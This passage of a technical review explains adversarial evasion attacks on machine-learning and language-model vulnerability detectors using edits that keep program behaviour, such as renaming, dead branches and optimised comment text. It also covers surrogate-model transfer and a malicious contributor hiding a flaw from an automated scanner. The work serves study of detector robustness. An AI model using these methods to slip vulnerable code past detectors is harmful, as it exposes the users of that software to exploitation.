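# Adversarial attacks on source-code models by edits that preserve program behaviour

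## Source-code models and the attacks on them

A vulnerability detector takes source code and estimates whether it contains a security flaw. Traditional detectors apply rules written by experts. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models on labelled examples, and in most of this work the model decides whether a single function is vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found this setup in 88% of the 81 papers it surveyed from leading software-engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024. An adversarial attack on such a model changes how the code is written, without changing what the program does, so that the model answers wrongly.

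The following C function copies a string into a 16-byte buffer.

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking how much room the destination has. `buf` has room for a name of up to 15 characters and its zero byte. A longer name overwrites whatever lies next to `buf` in memory, which can crash the program or let an intruder take it over. Here is the same function after two edits.

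```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char text[16];
    if (0) {
        printf("never printed\n");
    }
    strcpy(text, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", text);
}
```

The edited version renames the buffer and adds a branch whose condition is always false. Both versions greet short names the same way and overflow on the same long ones. Each change is a semantics-preserving edit, a change to source code meant to preserve the program's behaviour. The first changes an identifier (the name of a variable, function or other program element), and the second inserts dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used.

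A detector that followed the copy into the buffer would flag both versions. A trained model instead learns any features that correlate with the label "vulnerable" in its training examples. If functions with a variable called `buf` were vulnerable more often than others, the name alone raises the model's score, and renaming the variable can lower it. Risse and colleagues tested how well such features predict the label by training a simple classifier on word counts, without the order or structure of the code. It performed about as well as the best published detectors on three standard datasets. A model can therefore do well on those datasets without understanding the program, although this does not prove that the larger models rely on the same features.

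Risse and Böhme (2023) state in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* that a sound detector's answer should stay correct after a semantics-preserving edit and should change when an edit adds or removes a vulnerability. In the example, the detector should still flag the renamed version as vulnerable but should not flag a version that checks the length before copying.

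### Three kinds of detector

CodeBERT and UniXcoder are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They are small by today's standards, with about 125 million parameters each. Their input is a sequence of tokens, short runs of characters such as `strcpy`, `(` or a piece of a longer identifier. As Risse and Böhme describe the process, the model first converts each token into numbers by looking it up in a vocabulary and adding its position in the sequence. The transformer layers then combine these numbers into one representation of the function, and a final layer uses it to estimate the probability that the function is vulnerable. The function is classified as vulnerable if this probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

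Such a model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from a large body of code, for example by filling in hidden tokens. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) explains that UniXcoder's pre-training also includes syntax trees written out as text. In fine-tuning, researchers continue the training on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. These models accept only a limited number of tokens, and Li and colleagues point out that cutting a long function short can introduce label errors, because the cut may remove the flaw while the function is still labelled vulnerable.

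Graph neural networks take a program graph as input instead of a token sequence. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential one. A parser turns the function into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks the code into statements, then expressions, then single names and constants. Each element of the tree becomes a node that carries its type and source text, both encoded as numbers. Further edges record which statement can run after which (control flow), where the program reads and writes each variable (data flow), and which token follows which in the text. The network then updates every node several times with information from its neighbours, so the node for the `strcpy` call comes to reflect the buffer's declaration. Finally, the network combines all the nodes into one probability. Renaming the buffer changes the text stored at the nodes that mention it but leaves the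 edges unchanged, while inserting the false branch adds both nodes and edges.

Prompted large language models need no training on labelled functions. The user gives the model the code and a question about it, and the model replies in words. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 once with two worked examples and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Li and colleagues varied how the prompt represented the code. Some prompts contained the plain function, others a flattened syntax tree, and others the code with its data flow or library calls. Both groups also fine-tuned some large models, so the categories of prompted and fine-tuned models overlap.

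Whether graph networks or transformers detect vulnerable functions better depends partly on the amount of training data. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared a graph network called ReVeal with several families of transformers using the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags) with precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable). On one earlier dataset, ReVeal scored 12.8% and the transformers scored between 8.5% and 16.3%. When Chen and colleagues merged all the available datasets, the best transformer scored 47.2% and ReVeal scored 29.8%. On projects absent from the training data, F1 fell from 49% to 9.4%.

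The smaller trained models still detect vulnerabilities poorly. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, trained five detectors on data whose labels they had corrected. The best, a transformer called CodeT5, found 39.7% of the vulnerable functions, and 44.7% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. Such a detector therefore misses most vulnerable functions even without an attack, so an experiment on attacks has to start from the functions it catches before any edit.

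### The datasets and their labels

Four collections of C and C++ functions recur in this research. All four take their labels from commits, the recorded changes in a project's history. If a commit fixes a vulnerability, the function's earlier version is labelled vulnerable. Finding these commits is hard, as is deciding which of the changed functions contained the flaw.

To build the Devign dataset, Zhou and colleagues searched the histories of four projects for commit messages with security-related keywords. Four security researchers then spent 600 hours judging which commits fixed a vulnerability, and every function that a commit had changed received that commit's label. Zhou and colleagues released the data for two of the projects, the media library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. The commonly used version, part of the CodeXGLUE benchmark, has about 26,400 functions, 45.6% of them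 labelled "vulnerable".

Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) presented BigVul in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*. They followed links from the CVE database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to the corresponding code changes. BigVul covers 3,754 vulnerabilities from 348 projects. Chen and colleagues' DiverseVul draws on two websites that track security issues and contains 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable and 330,492 labelled safe, from 797 projects. In both datasets, every function that a fixing commit changed counts as vulnerable.

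Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid the errors that this rule causes. They pooled the commits of BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar collections, and labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function the commit changed, if the official description of the vulnerability named it, or if the description named its file and the commit changed nothing else in that file. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. All the commits in its test set are later than those in its training set. None of its vulnerable test functions has a copy in the training data, compared with 12.7% in BigVul.

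Several groups have checked Devign's labels by hand. Risse and Böhme spent up to ten minutes on each of 100 functions labelled vulnerable. They confirmed 68, rejected 23 and left 9 undecided. Risse and colleagues later had two researchers independently judge each of another 100, and confirmed only 47. Ding and colleagues put the confirmed share at 24%. The samples are small, and the results differ partly because the groups defined a vulnerable function differently. For instance, Ding and colleagues counted a function as safe when the flaw was spread over several functions, and Risse and colleagues did not count a function as vulnerable for calling a faulty one.

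Zhang and Chen had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, check all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul by running the code. For each function, the agent tried to rebuild the historical program, searched for an input that would trigger the flaw, and ran that input on the code before and after the fix. If the search failed, the agent could reject the label only by showing that the disputed code had run and explaining from the source why the label was wrong. Zhang and Chen then reviewed 581 of the decisions without knowing the agent's verdicts, and supported at least 90% in every group.

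| Dataset | Labels correct in hand checks reported by Ding and colleagues | Labels confirmed by Risse and colleagues, of 100 | Confirmed by Zhang and Chen | Rejected by Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47 | not covered | not covered |
| BigVul | 25% | 39 | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65 | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling rule | not covered | 92.2% | 1.5% |

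The last two columns omit the functions that the agent could not decide on, which make up a third of the total in DiverseVul. The first column's figures for BigVul and DiverseVul come from Chen and colleagues, and the BigVul figure is based on fewer than 50 functions. Even so, the methods produce the same order, with PrimeVul's labels far more reliable than BigVul's.

One commit to the compression library zstd shows how the wrong labels arise. It fixed a write past the end of an output buffer and changed four functions, all of which BigVul labels vulnerable. The agent traced the faulty write to one of them, and the commit had only added debugging messages to the other three. Risse and colleagues found that 29 of the 61 wrong labels in their BigVul sample belonged to functions changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere, such as callers that now had to pass a buffer size. In Devign, the most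 common cause was a commit that fixed no vulnerability.

Wrong labels distort measurements of a detector's quality. When Zhang and Chen re-scored LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, against corrected BigVul labels, its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The corrected test set also leaves out the unresolved functions, so relabelling does not account for the whole drop. Wrong labels also affect attack experiments. If a detector flags a safe function that is mislabelled as vulnerable, and an edit changes the prediction to "safe", the experiment counts this as a successful attack even though the new prediction is correct. Risse and Böhme expect comparisons between edited and unedited code to hold up despite such errors, because the same labels apply to both. That is reasonable for an average change in accuracy, but it gives less support to a claim that a certain share of real vulnerabilities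 escaped detection.

A correct label may still be impossible to infer from the function alone. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 vulnerable functions across three datasets, and in every case they needed information from outside the function. The same is true of `greet`, because the overflow never happens if every caller limits `name` to 15 characters.

### Evasion and the attacker's access

Adversarial attacks began with images, when researchers found in the early 2010s that changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The method depends on pixel values being continuous, because the attacker computes the direction in which each value should move and shifts it a little. Program text can't be shifted this way, since no identifier is a small step from `buf` as one shade of grey is from the next. Attacks on text replace words with synonyms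 or add typing errors, but a typing error in code usually stops it from compiling.

Around 2019 and 2020, researchers developed attacks that preserve program behaviour. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) used only variable renaming and dead code insertion, since both are safe without any analysis of what the program does. Their search method, DAMP, uses the model's gradients to choose the new name. They tested it on a model that predicts names for Java functions. The model correctly predicted "sort" for a sorting function with a probability of 98.5%, but after they renamed one variable, it predicted "contains" with a probability above 99.9%.

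This is evasion at test time: the attacker changes only the input, not the trained model or its training data. In the notation of Yefet and colleagues, a model M gives the correct answer y for a program P, so that M(P) = y. The attacker looks for a program P′ that behaves like P but for which M gives a different answer. In a targeted attack the attacker picks that answer in advance, as with "contains" above, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. The two are the same for a detector that answers only "vulnerable" or "safe", because each function has just one wrong answer. The direction of the error still matters, since an attacker may want to hide a flaw, like the malicious contributor to an open-source project whom Yefet and colleagues describe, or to provoke false alarms about safe code.

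Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how changing each part of the input would affect the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit code and observe the outputs, usually including the score. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the final answer. Suppose that renaming `buf` lowers the score for `greet` from 0.91 to 0.74. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the edit helped and can build on it, but an attacker with label-only access sees "vulnerable" both times and learns only that the edit was not enough.

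Limiting access to a model protects it less than it appears to. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker can query the model, train a surrogate to imitate its answers, and use white-box access to the surrogate to craft the attack. The attack transfers if the same edited program also misleads the original model.

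## What defines a problem-space attack on code

Someone attacking a source-code model has to submit a program, even though the model computes with numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a general definition of attacks under this condition. It defines the problem space as the set of real objects that an attacker can edit, and the feature space as the set of numerical representations that a model computes from those objects. Its experiments concern malicious Android apps, but the definitions also apply to source code.

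### From programs to vectors

A feature mapping φ turns a program P into a list of numbers x = φ(P), called its feature vector. A crude detector might count only how often `buf`, `strcpy`, `if` and `else` occur in a function. The original `greet` contains `buf` three times and `strcpy` once, so its vector is (3, 1, 0, 0).

The model computes a score for each class from this vector and answers with the highest-scoring class. Pierazzi and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a function f. It takes the highest score among the classes the attacker does not want and subtracts the score of the class the attacker does want, so it is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. For a detector with two answers and an attacker who wants "safe", f is the score for "vulnerable" minus the score for "safe". Suppose that for the crude detector this difference is

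f(x) = 0.3 × `buf` + 1.0 × `strcpy` + 0.1 × `if` − 0.5 × `else` − 0.8

where each word stands for its count. The original `greet` gets 0.9 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.1, so the detector flags it. Renaming the buffer to `text` lowers f to 0.2, which is not enough.

A feature-space attack works on the vector alone, looking for the change δ that minimises f(x + δ) within constraints Ω on how the numbers may change. Suppose Ω allows each count to rise by at most one, requires counts to be non-negative integers, and fixes the number of `strcpy` calls. The best change then removes all three occurrences of `buf` and adds one `else`, giving the vector (0, 1, 0, 1) with f = −0.3, which the detector would classify as safe. But no valid C function has this vector, because every `else` needs an `if`.

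This is a small case of what Pierazzi and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem. Some vectors correspond to no program and others to many, so an attacker generally cannot compute a good vector and translate it back into code. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define a problem-space attack by the edits the attacker applies, as a sequence of transformations that each turn one program into another. The attacker looks for the sequence T that makes f(φ(T(P))) as small as possible while the edited program T(P) satisfies four constraints.

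### The four constraints

The available transformations are the edits the attacker can make automatically. For `greet`, these are renaming local variables and inserting branches that never run. A robustness result holds only for the set of edits considered. For example, an attacker who could also replace `strcpy` with a hand-written copying loop would lower the crude detector's f by a further 1.0 and keep the overflow.

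The edited program must also preserve the semantics of the original. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat two programs as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a suite. For `greet`, the suite might call both versions with "Ada" and with a name of exactly 15 characters, then compare what they print. An attacker can also argue that the programs are equivalent from how the edit is constructed. For example, a branch behind `if (0)` cannot affect the output because it never runs.

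Plausibility means that a person inspecting the edited program would take it for an ordinary one. Assessing it usually requires human judges. The name `text` is as natural for a buffer as `buf`. A branch that prints "never printed" would look suspicious, even though programmers do sometimes disable code with `if (0)`.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing, the ordinary steps without machine learning that the defender applies to code before the model reads it. For such a step A, Pierazzi and colleagues require A(T(P)) = T(P), meaning that the step must leave the edited program unchanged. A tool that deletes unreachable code would remove the false branch from `greet`, so that edit violates the constraint. The new variable name would survive this tool, but not one that replaces every local name with a numbered placeholder. The equation is stricter than the idea behind it, because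 a formatter that only adjusts spacing violates it by changing the text of T(P), although the attack may work just as well afterwards. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, list "absent artifacts" in place of this constraint.

Meeting one constraint can make another harder to meet. Pierazzi and colleagues copied code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and placed it behind conditions that are always false but hard for program analysis to recognise as false. This protects the inserted code from dead-code removal. But someone reviewing a short C function would probably pay more attention to such a condition than to `if (0)`.

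### Side-effect features and the existence of an attack

In the crude detector, an attacker who wants an `else` must also add an `if`. Renaming the buffer and inserting `if (0) { } else { }` gives the vector (0, 1, 1, 1) and an f of −0.2, compared with −0.3 for the vector that no program has. The extra `if` is a side-effect feature, one that changes only because the edited program has to satisfy the constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues write the side effects as a vector η, so the features of the edited program are x + δ + η. Here η is (0, 0, 1, 0).

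Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and usually nobody can predict them for every program. The same inserted code may have different side effects in two programs, for instance because one already uses a name that the code needs. To measure side effects, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted each piece of harmless code into a minimal app, recorded all the features that came with it, and used these records to choose pieces for the real attack.

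They also prove two conditions for an attack to exist. The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists under Ω. If some valid sequence of edits fools the model, it changes the program's feature vector by some δ. Every valid edit respects Ω, because Ω contains only restrictions that follow from the constraints on programs. So δ is an allowed change that makes f negative, which is a feature-space attack. Therefore, if no allowed vector makes f negative, the attacker can stop searching.

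A feature-space attack does not guarantee that a problem-space attack exists. Suppose the crude detector gave `if` a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.1. The impossible vector (0, 1, 0, 1) would still have f = −0.3, but each inserted pair of `if` and `else` would raise f by 0.1, so no number of such branches would hide the flaw.

The sufficient condition adds that for every change δ allowed by Ω, the attacker knows a valid sequence of edits that produces exactly x + δ. The proof builds the attack one feature at a time. For each entry of δ, it applies an edit that changes that feature by the required amount and leaves the others unchanged. Pixels meet this condition because an attacker can set each one independently, but code rarely does. Pierazzi and colleagues note, however, that an attacker with exact control over only some features can restrict the search to those. In the crude detector, the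 count of `buf` is such a feature, because renaming sets it to zero without changing the other three.

The number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort because one edit can change many features. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector, and a hardened version designed to force attackers to change more features. Evading the hardened version did require more feature changes, but every malicious app that their tool could edit without a software error evaded both detectors. The tool edited between 73% and 90% of the apps without such an error, depending on the setting. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

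### Two ways to search

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main strategies for finding the edits. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker computes which features to change and in which direction, then looks for edits that approximately produce those changes. Their Android attack ranks pieces of harmless code in this way. In a problem-driven search, the attacker edits the program and uses the model's response to choose the next edit. This search needs no gradient but can take many queries.

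Neural code models fall between image models and models that use hand-designed features. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and all the computation from the embeddings to the final score is differentiable. An attacker with white-box access can therefore calculate how the score would respond if the embedding of `buf` moved slightly in any direction. But the step from program text to embeddings is discrete, so a point halfway between the embeddings of `buf` and `text` corresponds to no token. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising replacements and then has to pick a real token and check its effect. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise describe the mapping in attacks on text classifiers as differentiable but not invertible.

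Code adds restrictions that ordinary text lacks. A new variable name must be legal C, must not clash with another name in scope, and must replace the old one everywhere, so a single edit changes several positions in the input. Renaming can also have side effects. If the model splits the new name into more tokens than the old one, everything after it moves to a later position, and the last lines of a long function may then fall beyond the model's input limit. In a graph network, gradients can be computed for the numbers stored at the nodes, but a parser decides which nodes and edges exist, so a branch cannot be added to a function in small steps.

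### An early attack on authorship attribution

*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) presented a complete problem-driven attack before the formal definition was published, and influenced that definition. The attack targets models that identify a program's author from coding style, which may include a preference for `while` loops over `for` loops or habitual variable names. The attacker has black-box access and sees the score for each candidate author.

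Quiring and colleagues collected 1,632 C++ programs by 204 participants in the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming competition. All the participants had solved the same eight problems, so models that identify a program's author had to rely on style more than on subject. The researchers rebuilt two published attribution methods as targets for the attack. One is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and it uses syntax-tree features as well as words and symbols. The other is a recurrent neural network that uses only words and symbols. Before the attack, the random forest identified the right author in 90.4% of cases and the neural network in 88.4%.

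The available transformations were 36 automatic edits. Some exchange `for` and `while` loops or move a block into a new function, while others change data types, replace one output function with another, or rename variables. Because a single edit often leaves the model's score where it was, a search that only ever takes the best next step tends to get stuck. Quiring and colleagues used Monte-Carlo tree search instead, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Each node of the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is an edit. The search repeats the following steps:

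1. It selects a node, balancing versions that have scored well against versions it has hardly explored.
2. From that node it tries several sequences of up to five edits and asks the model to score the results.
3. It adds these versions to the tree and passes their scores back to all the nodes on the way to the root.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attack makes the first edit whose branch has the best average score and starts again from the edited program. It stops when the model gives the desired answer or when the scores no longer improve.

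When the goal was attribution to any wrong author, the attack succeeded for 99% of the programs that the models had attributed correctly. Most successful attacks changed fewer than five lines in files averaging 74 lines. Against the random forest, most still altered about half of the features, partly because its weighting scheme spreads a small change across many feature values.

Imitating a particular author is harder. Among 20 randomly chosen programmers, the attack made one programmer's code pass for another's in 77.3% of attempts against the random forest and 81.3% against the neural network when it could use two other files by the person being imitated. Without those files, the rates were 71.2% and 69.1%. Quiring and colleagues also attacked a surrogate for the random forest, trained on separate data. Of the programs that fooled the surrogate, 79% also fooled the original, and the overall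 success rate against the original was 52%.

The study also checked the other constraints. Every edited program gave the same output as its original on the competition's test file. For robustness to preprocessing, the study excluded layout changes, which a formatting tool can undo. For plausibility, 15 students and professionals each judged six files, half of them edited, and classified 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence that the edits are hard to spot, because there were only 90 judgements and competition code is often untidy to begin with.

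### Compiling, behaving the same and keeping the label

Papers on these attacks often call their edits "semantics-preserving" when the evidence supports only a narrower claim. A paper might claim that an edited program compiles, that it behaves as before, or that its true label stays the same. Each claim needs its own evidence, as a few edits to `greet` show.

| Edit to `greet` | Compiles | Same output for names of up to 15 characters | Still vulnerable |
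|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `buf` everywhere | yes | yes | yes |
| Rename `buf` only where it is declared | no | no program to run | no program to run |
| Print "Hi" instead of "Hello" | yes | no | yes |
| Reject names longer than 15 characters | yes | yes | no |

Adding a statement that prints "Hi" to a vulnerable program changes its behaviour, but the correct label is still "vulnerable". This label-preserving edit would be a fair test of a vulnerability detector, but it does not meet the usual definition of an attack, which requires the program's behaviour to stay the same.

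The length check is a harder case because it removes the flaw, yet the edited function still passes every test that uses short names. Tests with longer names are not enough on their own, because the C standard does not define what a program does after it writes past the end of a buffer. The repaired function therefore behaves like the original on every input for which the original has defined behaviour. To show that an edit preserves the label, a researcher has to check for the flaw itself, for example by running both versions with a long name under a tool that reports writes outside the buffer.

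One of the edits by Quiring and colleagues replaces a C++ string, which grows to fit its contents, with an array of 1,000 characters. They acknowledge that the two are not strictly equivalent, though the competition's tests did not expose the difference. Before C++20, the same input statement overflows the array if it reads a word that is too long, so the edit can add a vulnerability to safe code. This did not matter for authorship attribution, because the true author stays the same, but the edit could change the correct answer for a vulnerability detector.

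In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) place the attacker's text in carriers, which are parts of a program that can hold such text without changing its behaviour, such as comments, dead branches and variable names. They checked the syntax of 5,000 functions with a parser and ran a compiler on the 1,434 that could be compiled separately. In that smaller group, 90.9% still compiled after renaming, so supposedly safe edits do sometimes fail. They argue from the construction of the edits that the flaw remains in the source code, but they do not claim to have proved that the programs run identically. The argument is convincing for comments, but for variables it depends on correct renaming.

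### Who would attack a vulnerability detector

Sun and colleagues consider an automated scanner that checks code before a project accepts it and blocks whatever it flags, with no human review. The attacker has code with a known flaw that the scanner detects, and wants the code to pass with the flaw intact. A malicious contributor to an open-source project would gain from this because the flaw could later give access to every system that runs the software. A supplier or a hurried developer might also want the code to pass, without planning to exploit the flaw.

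A malicious contributor could instead write a subtler flaw. Sun and colleagues leave a comparison of the effort involved outside their study, but this alternative is a serious objection when the attacker is free to choose the flaw. The best detector that Zhang and Chen trained missed about 60% of vulnerable functions without any attack, so an attacker could prepare a few different flaws and submit one that it misses. A subtle flaw may also get past a human reviewer, who would probably question a comment full of meaningless characters.

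Disguising a flaw makes more sense when the attacker cannot choose it, for example because it already exists in code that must go through the check again, or when the attacker has many flaws to hide. Sun and colleagues optimise one string and reuse it across functions and models. They put the time needed to optimise directly against a 32-billion-parameter model at about 20 hours per carrier on one high-end graphics processor. Building the string on a smaller surrogate model avoids this long optimisation. The threat is therefore most credible where the automated check is the only barrier and the same detector checks a large amount of code.

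A broader objection is that gradient-based attacks may not reflect what real attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined the gap between research on adversarial machine learning and security practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that monitor network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a system's weights and have no intended way to query it, so simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

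The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful evasion may never be discovered. The objection also applies only partly to code, because a contributor usually learns whether a submission has passed and can download an open model to use as a surrogate. An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search for a successful edit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random variations of a file and keeps the best, rather than using gradients to choose which variations to try. Quiring and colleagues also succeeded without gradients. Gradients may make the search more efficient, so experiments that use them are better read as estimates of how badly a detector can fail than as predictions of what criminals will do.

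Programmers routinely rename variables and leave disabled code behind, even when there is no attacker. If such an edit changes a detector's answer, the detector's users have a reliability problem. Sun and colleagues also warn that a detector with good benchmark scores can remain brittle to innocuous changes in real use. This is a good reason to study semantics-preserving edits, but an optimised attack's success rate should not be treated as the error rate under ordinary refactoring. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, optimised text in comments succeeded 91.5% of the time and random text only 13.2%. Programmers' ordinary edits are not random either, so measuring their effect requires experiments with real edits.

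## The edits and what each changes in the model's input

An edit affects a detector only if it changes the detector's input. *CODE-MVP* (2022) describes how a compiler parses source text into a syntax tree, translates the tree into an intermediate form, and builds the control-flow and data-flow graphs from that form. Each step drops some detail, so an edit can change the text without changing the graphs.

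In the original `greet`, control flow runs in a straight line from the declaration of `buf` through `strcpy` to `printf`. Data flows from the parameter `name` into `strcpy`, which writes `buf`, and then to `printf`, which reads `buf`. Graph networks receive some combination of these structures as input. UniXcoder was pre-trained on syntax trees, but Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *NATGVD* that it takes no graph as input when it classifies a function. A change of structure therefore reaches such a model only as a change in the text.

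Published edits fall roughly into six families.

### Renaming

```c
strcpy(buf, name);     // before
strcpy(text, name);    // after
```

A consistent rename changes the variable's tokens and the matching leaves of the syntax tree, but no edges in either flow graph. Rath and colleagues found that three earlier renaming attacks changed the average number of edges per node in the program graph by at most 0.004%. Their own structural rewrites changed it by 10.9%.

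The number of tokens can change too, because a language model's tokenizer splits identifiers according to how often character sequences occurred in its training text. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example in which `input_clipboard` becomes three tokens (`input`, `_clip` and `board`), while `inputClipboard` becomes two (`input` and `Clipboard`).

Attackers can also rename parameters, the fields of data structures and the function itself, but renaming the function requires changing every call to it in other files. Ordinary renaming does not change `strcpy`, the token that points most directly to the flaw, because that name belongs to the C library.

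### Comments, spacing and disabled blocks

Before:

```c
strcpy(buf, name);
```

After:

```c
/* build the greeting */
#ifdef OLD_GREETING
puts("Hi");
#endif
strcpy( buf, name );
```

The compiler drops the comment and, unless the build defines `OLD_GREETING`, everything between `#ifdef` and `#endif`. The syntax tree and both flow graphs of the compiled program stay the same, but a transformer or a prompted model that works on uncompiled source receives all the added text. A graph network's input depends on its parser. Some parsers keep comments as nodes, and a parser that does not run the preprocessor may treat the disabled block as ordinary code.

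Text that does not execute can contain anything, including code. One of the eleven edits that Risse and Böhme tested adds code from the training set as a comment, and another deletes all existing comments. Deletion can remove a comment that might have influenced the prediction, such as "the caller checks the length".

Changes to spacing can also alter a model's input, though less obviously. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, define formatting edits as those that change no tokens. Such edits leave a C compiler's tokens unchanged, because C ignores extra spaces between symbols, but they can change a language model's tokens. In one TokDrift example, `.factorial` becomes the tokens `.factor` and `ial`, but with a space after the dot it becomes `.` and ` factorial`. Li and colleagues applied such spacing and naming-style edits to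 Java and Python programs and gave them to nine language models, which had to fix, summarise or translate the code. For the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the output went from correct to incorrect or the reverse in 6.09% of the cases where an edit had changed the input. Many of these changes cancelled out, and no edit lowered average accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points. The figures show that spacing can affect a model's output, but none of the tasks was vulnerability detection, so they do not show that spacing can hide a flaw.

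### Dead code

Before:

```c
strcpy(buf, name);
printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
```

After:

```c
int count = 0;
strcpy(buf, name);
if (0) {
    buf[0] = '\0';
}
printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
```

The unused variable `count` adds tokens, a small subtree in the syntax tree and one node in the control-flow graph, with no new branch. It adds no data-flow edge because nothing reads the variable.

The branch has a larger effect. Control flow now forks at the condition and rejoins before `printf`. An analysis that does not evaluate the condition also records a possible write to `buf` inside the branch, so `printf` appears to receive its text from two places. If the branch only printed a fixed message, the data flow between the existing statements would stay the same. The attacker can control how much a dead branch changes the graph by choosing which variables appear in it.

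Neither a disabled preprocessor block nor a dead branch has any effect when the program runs. The preprocessor removes the disabled block before the compiler parses the code, whereas the dead branch looks exactly like code that could run. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the dead branch as a test of whether a detector can work out that a simple condition is always false.

### Control-flow rewrites

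The original `greet` has no loop or condition to rewrite. Suppose that it copied the name by hand, with the same overflow:

```c
for (i = 0; name[i] != '\0'; i++) {
    buf[i] = name[i];
}
```

A `while` loop can do the same:

```c
i = 0;
while (name[i] != '\0') {
    buf[i] = name[i];
    i++;
}
```

Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop changes the keyword and moves `i++` later in the token sequence. In the syntax tree, a `for` node with four parts becomes an assignment followed by a `while` node with two parts. But the program still sets `i`, tests the condition, copies a character, increments `i` and tests again, so the control-flow graph can stay almost the same. Rath and colleagues expect only minor effects on data flow, between the uses of the loop variable.

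Negating a condition swaps two branches. Here a version of `greet` first checks that it received a name at all:

```c
if (name != NULL)
    strcpy(buf, name);
else
    buf[0] = '\0';
```

The negated version is:

```c
if (name == NULL)
    buf[0] = '\0';
else
    strcpy(buf, name);
```

The subtrees for the two branches swap places in the tree, as do their statements in the token sequence. In the control-flow graph, the "true" edge now leads where the "false" edge led before. The data flow is unchanged. Writing the new condition as `!(name != NULL)` also adds nodes to the tree. In an example from the emulator QEMU, Rath and colleagues found that such a negation created two new nodes and lengthened the path between some existing ones.

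Splitting a condition can change the graphs more. A statement that runs if A and B are both true can move into two nested `if` statements, which turns one decision into two. If it runs when either A or B is true, the usual rewrite copies the statement for each case. If that statement is the `strcpy` call, the new function contains two copies of the dangerous line, each with its own control-flow and data-flow edges. Partial loop unrolling also duplicates code, because it writes out some of a loop's repetitions separately. It is one of five edits to Python programs in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025).

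### Data and expression rewrites

These edits express the same value or calculation differently, which changes the token sequence. The 18 edits in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) include several of this kind, such as swapping the sides of a comparison and writing out an increment in full. None of the following examples adds a branch.

| Before | After | Change in the syntax tree | Change in data flow |
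|---|---|---|---|
| `char buf[16];` | `char buf[0x10];` | the text of one leaf | none |
| `char buf[16];` | `char buf[8 + 8];` | a number becomes an addition | none |
| `i++;` | `i = i + 1;` | an increment becomes an assignment and an addition | none |
| `a < b` | `b > a` | the operands trade places | none |
| `buf[i] = name[i];` | `char c = name[i]; buf[i] = c;` | an extra declaration | the character passes through `c` |

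These small edits can affect the detail that a vulnerability depends on. The overflow in `greet` depends on the buffer's size, which a detector has to recover by adding 8 and 8. The last rewrite in the table also lengthens the path from the attacker-controlled input to the buffer and adds one statement to the control flow.

### Function-level changes

Part of a function can move into a helper:

```c
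static void copy_name(char *dest, const char *src) {
    strcpy(dest, src);
}

void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    copy_name(buf, name);
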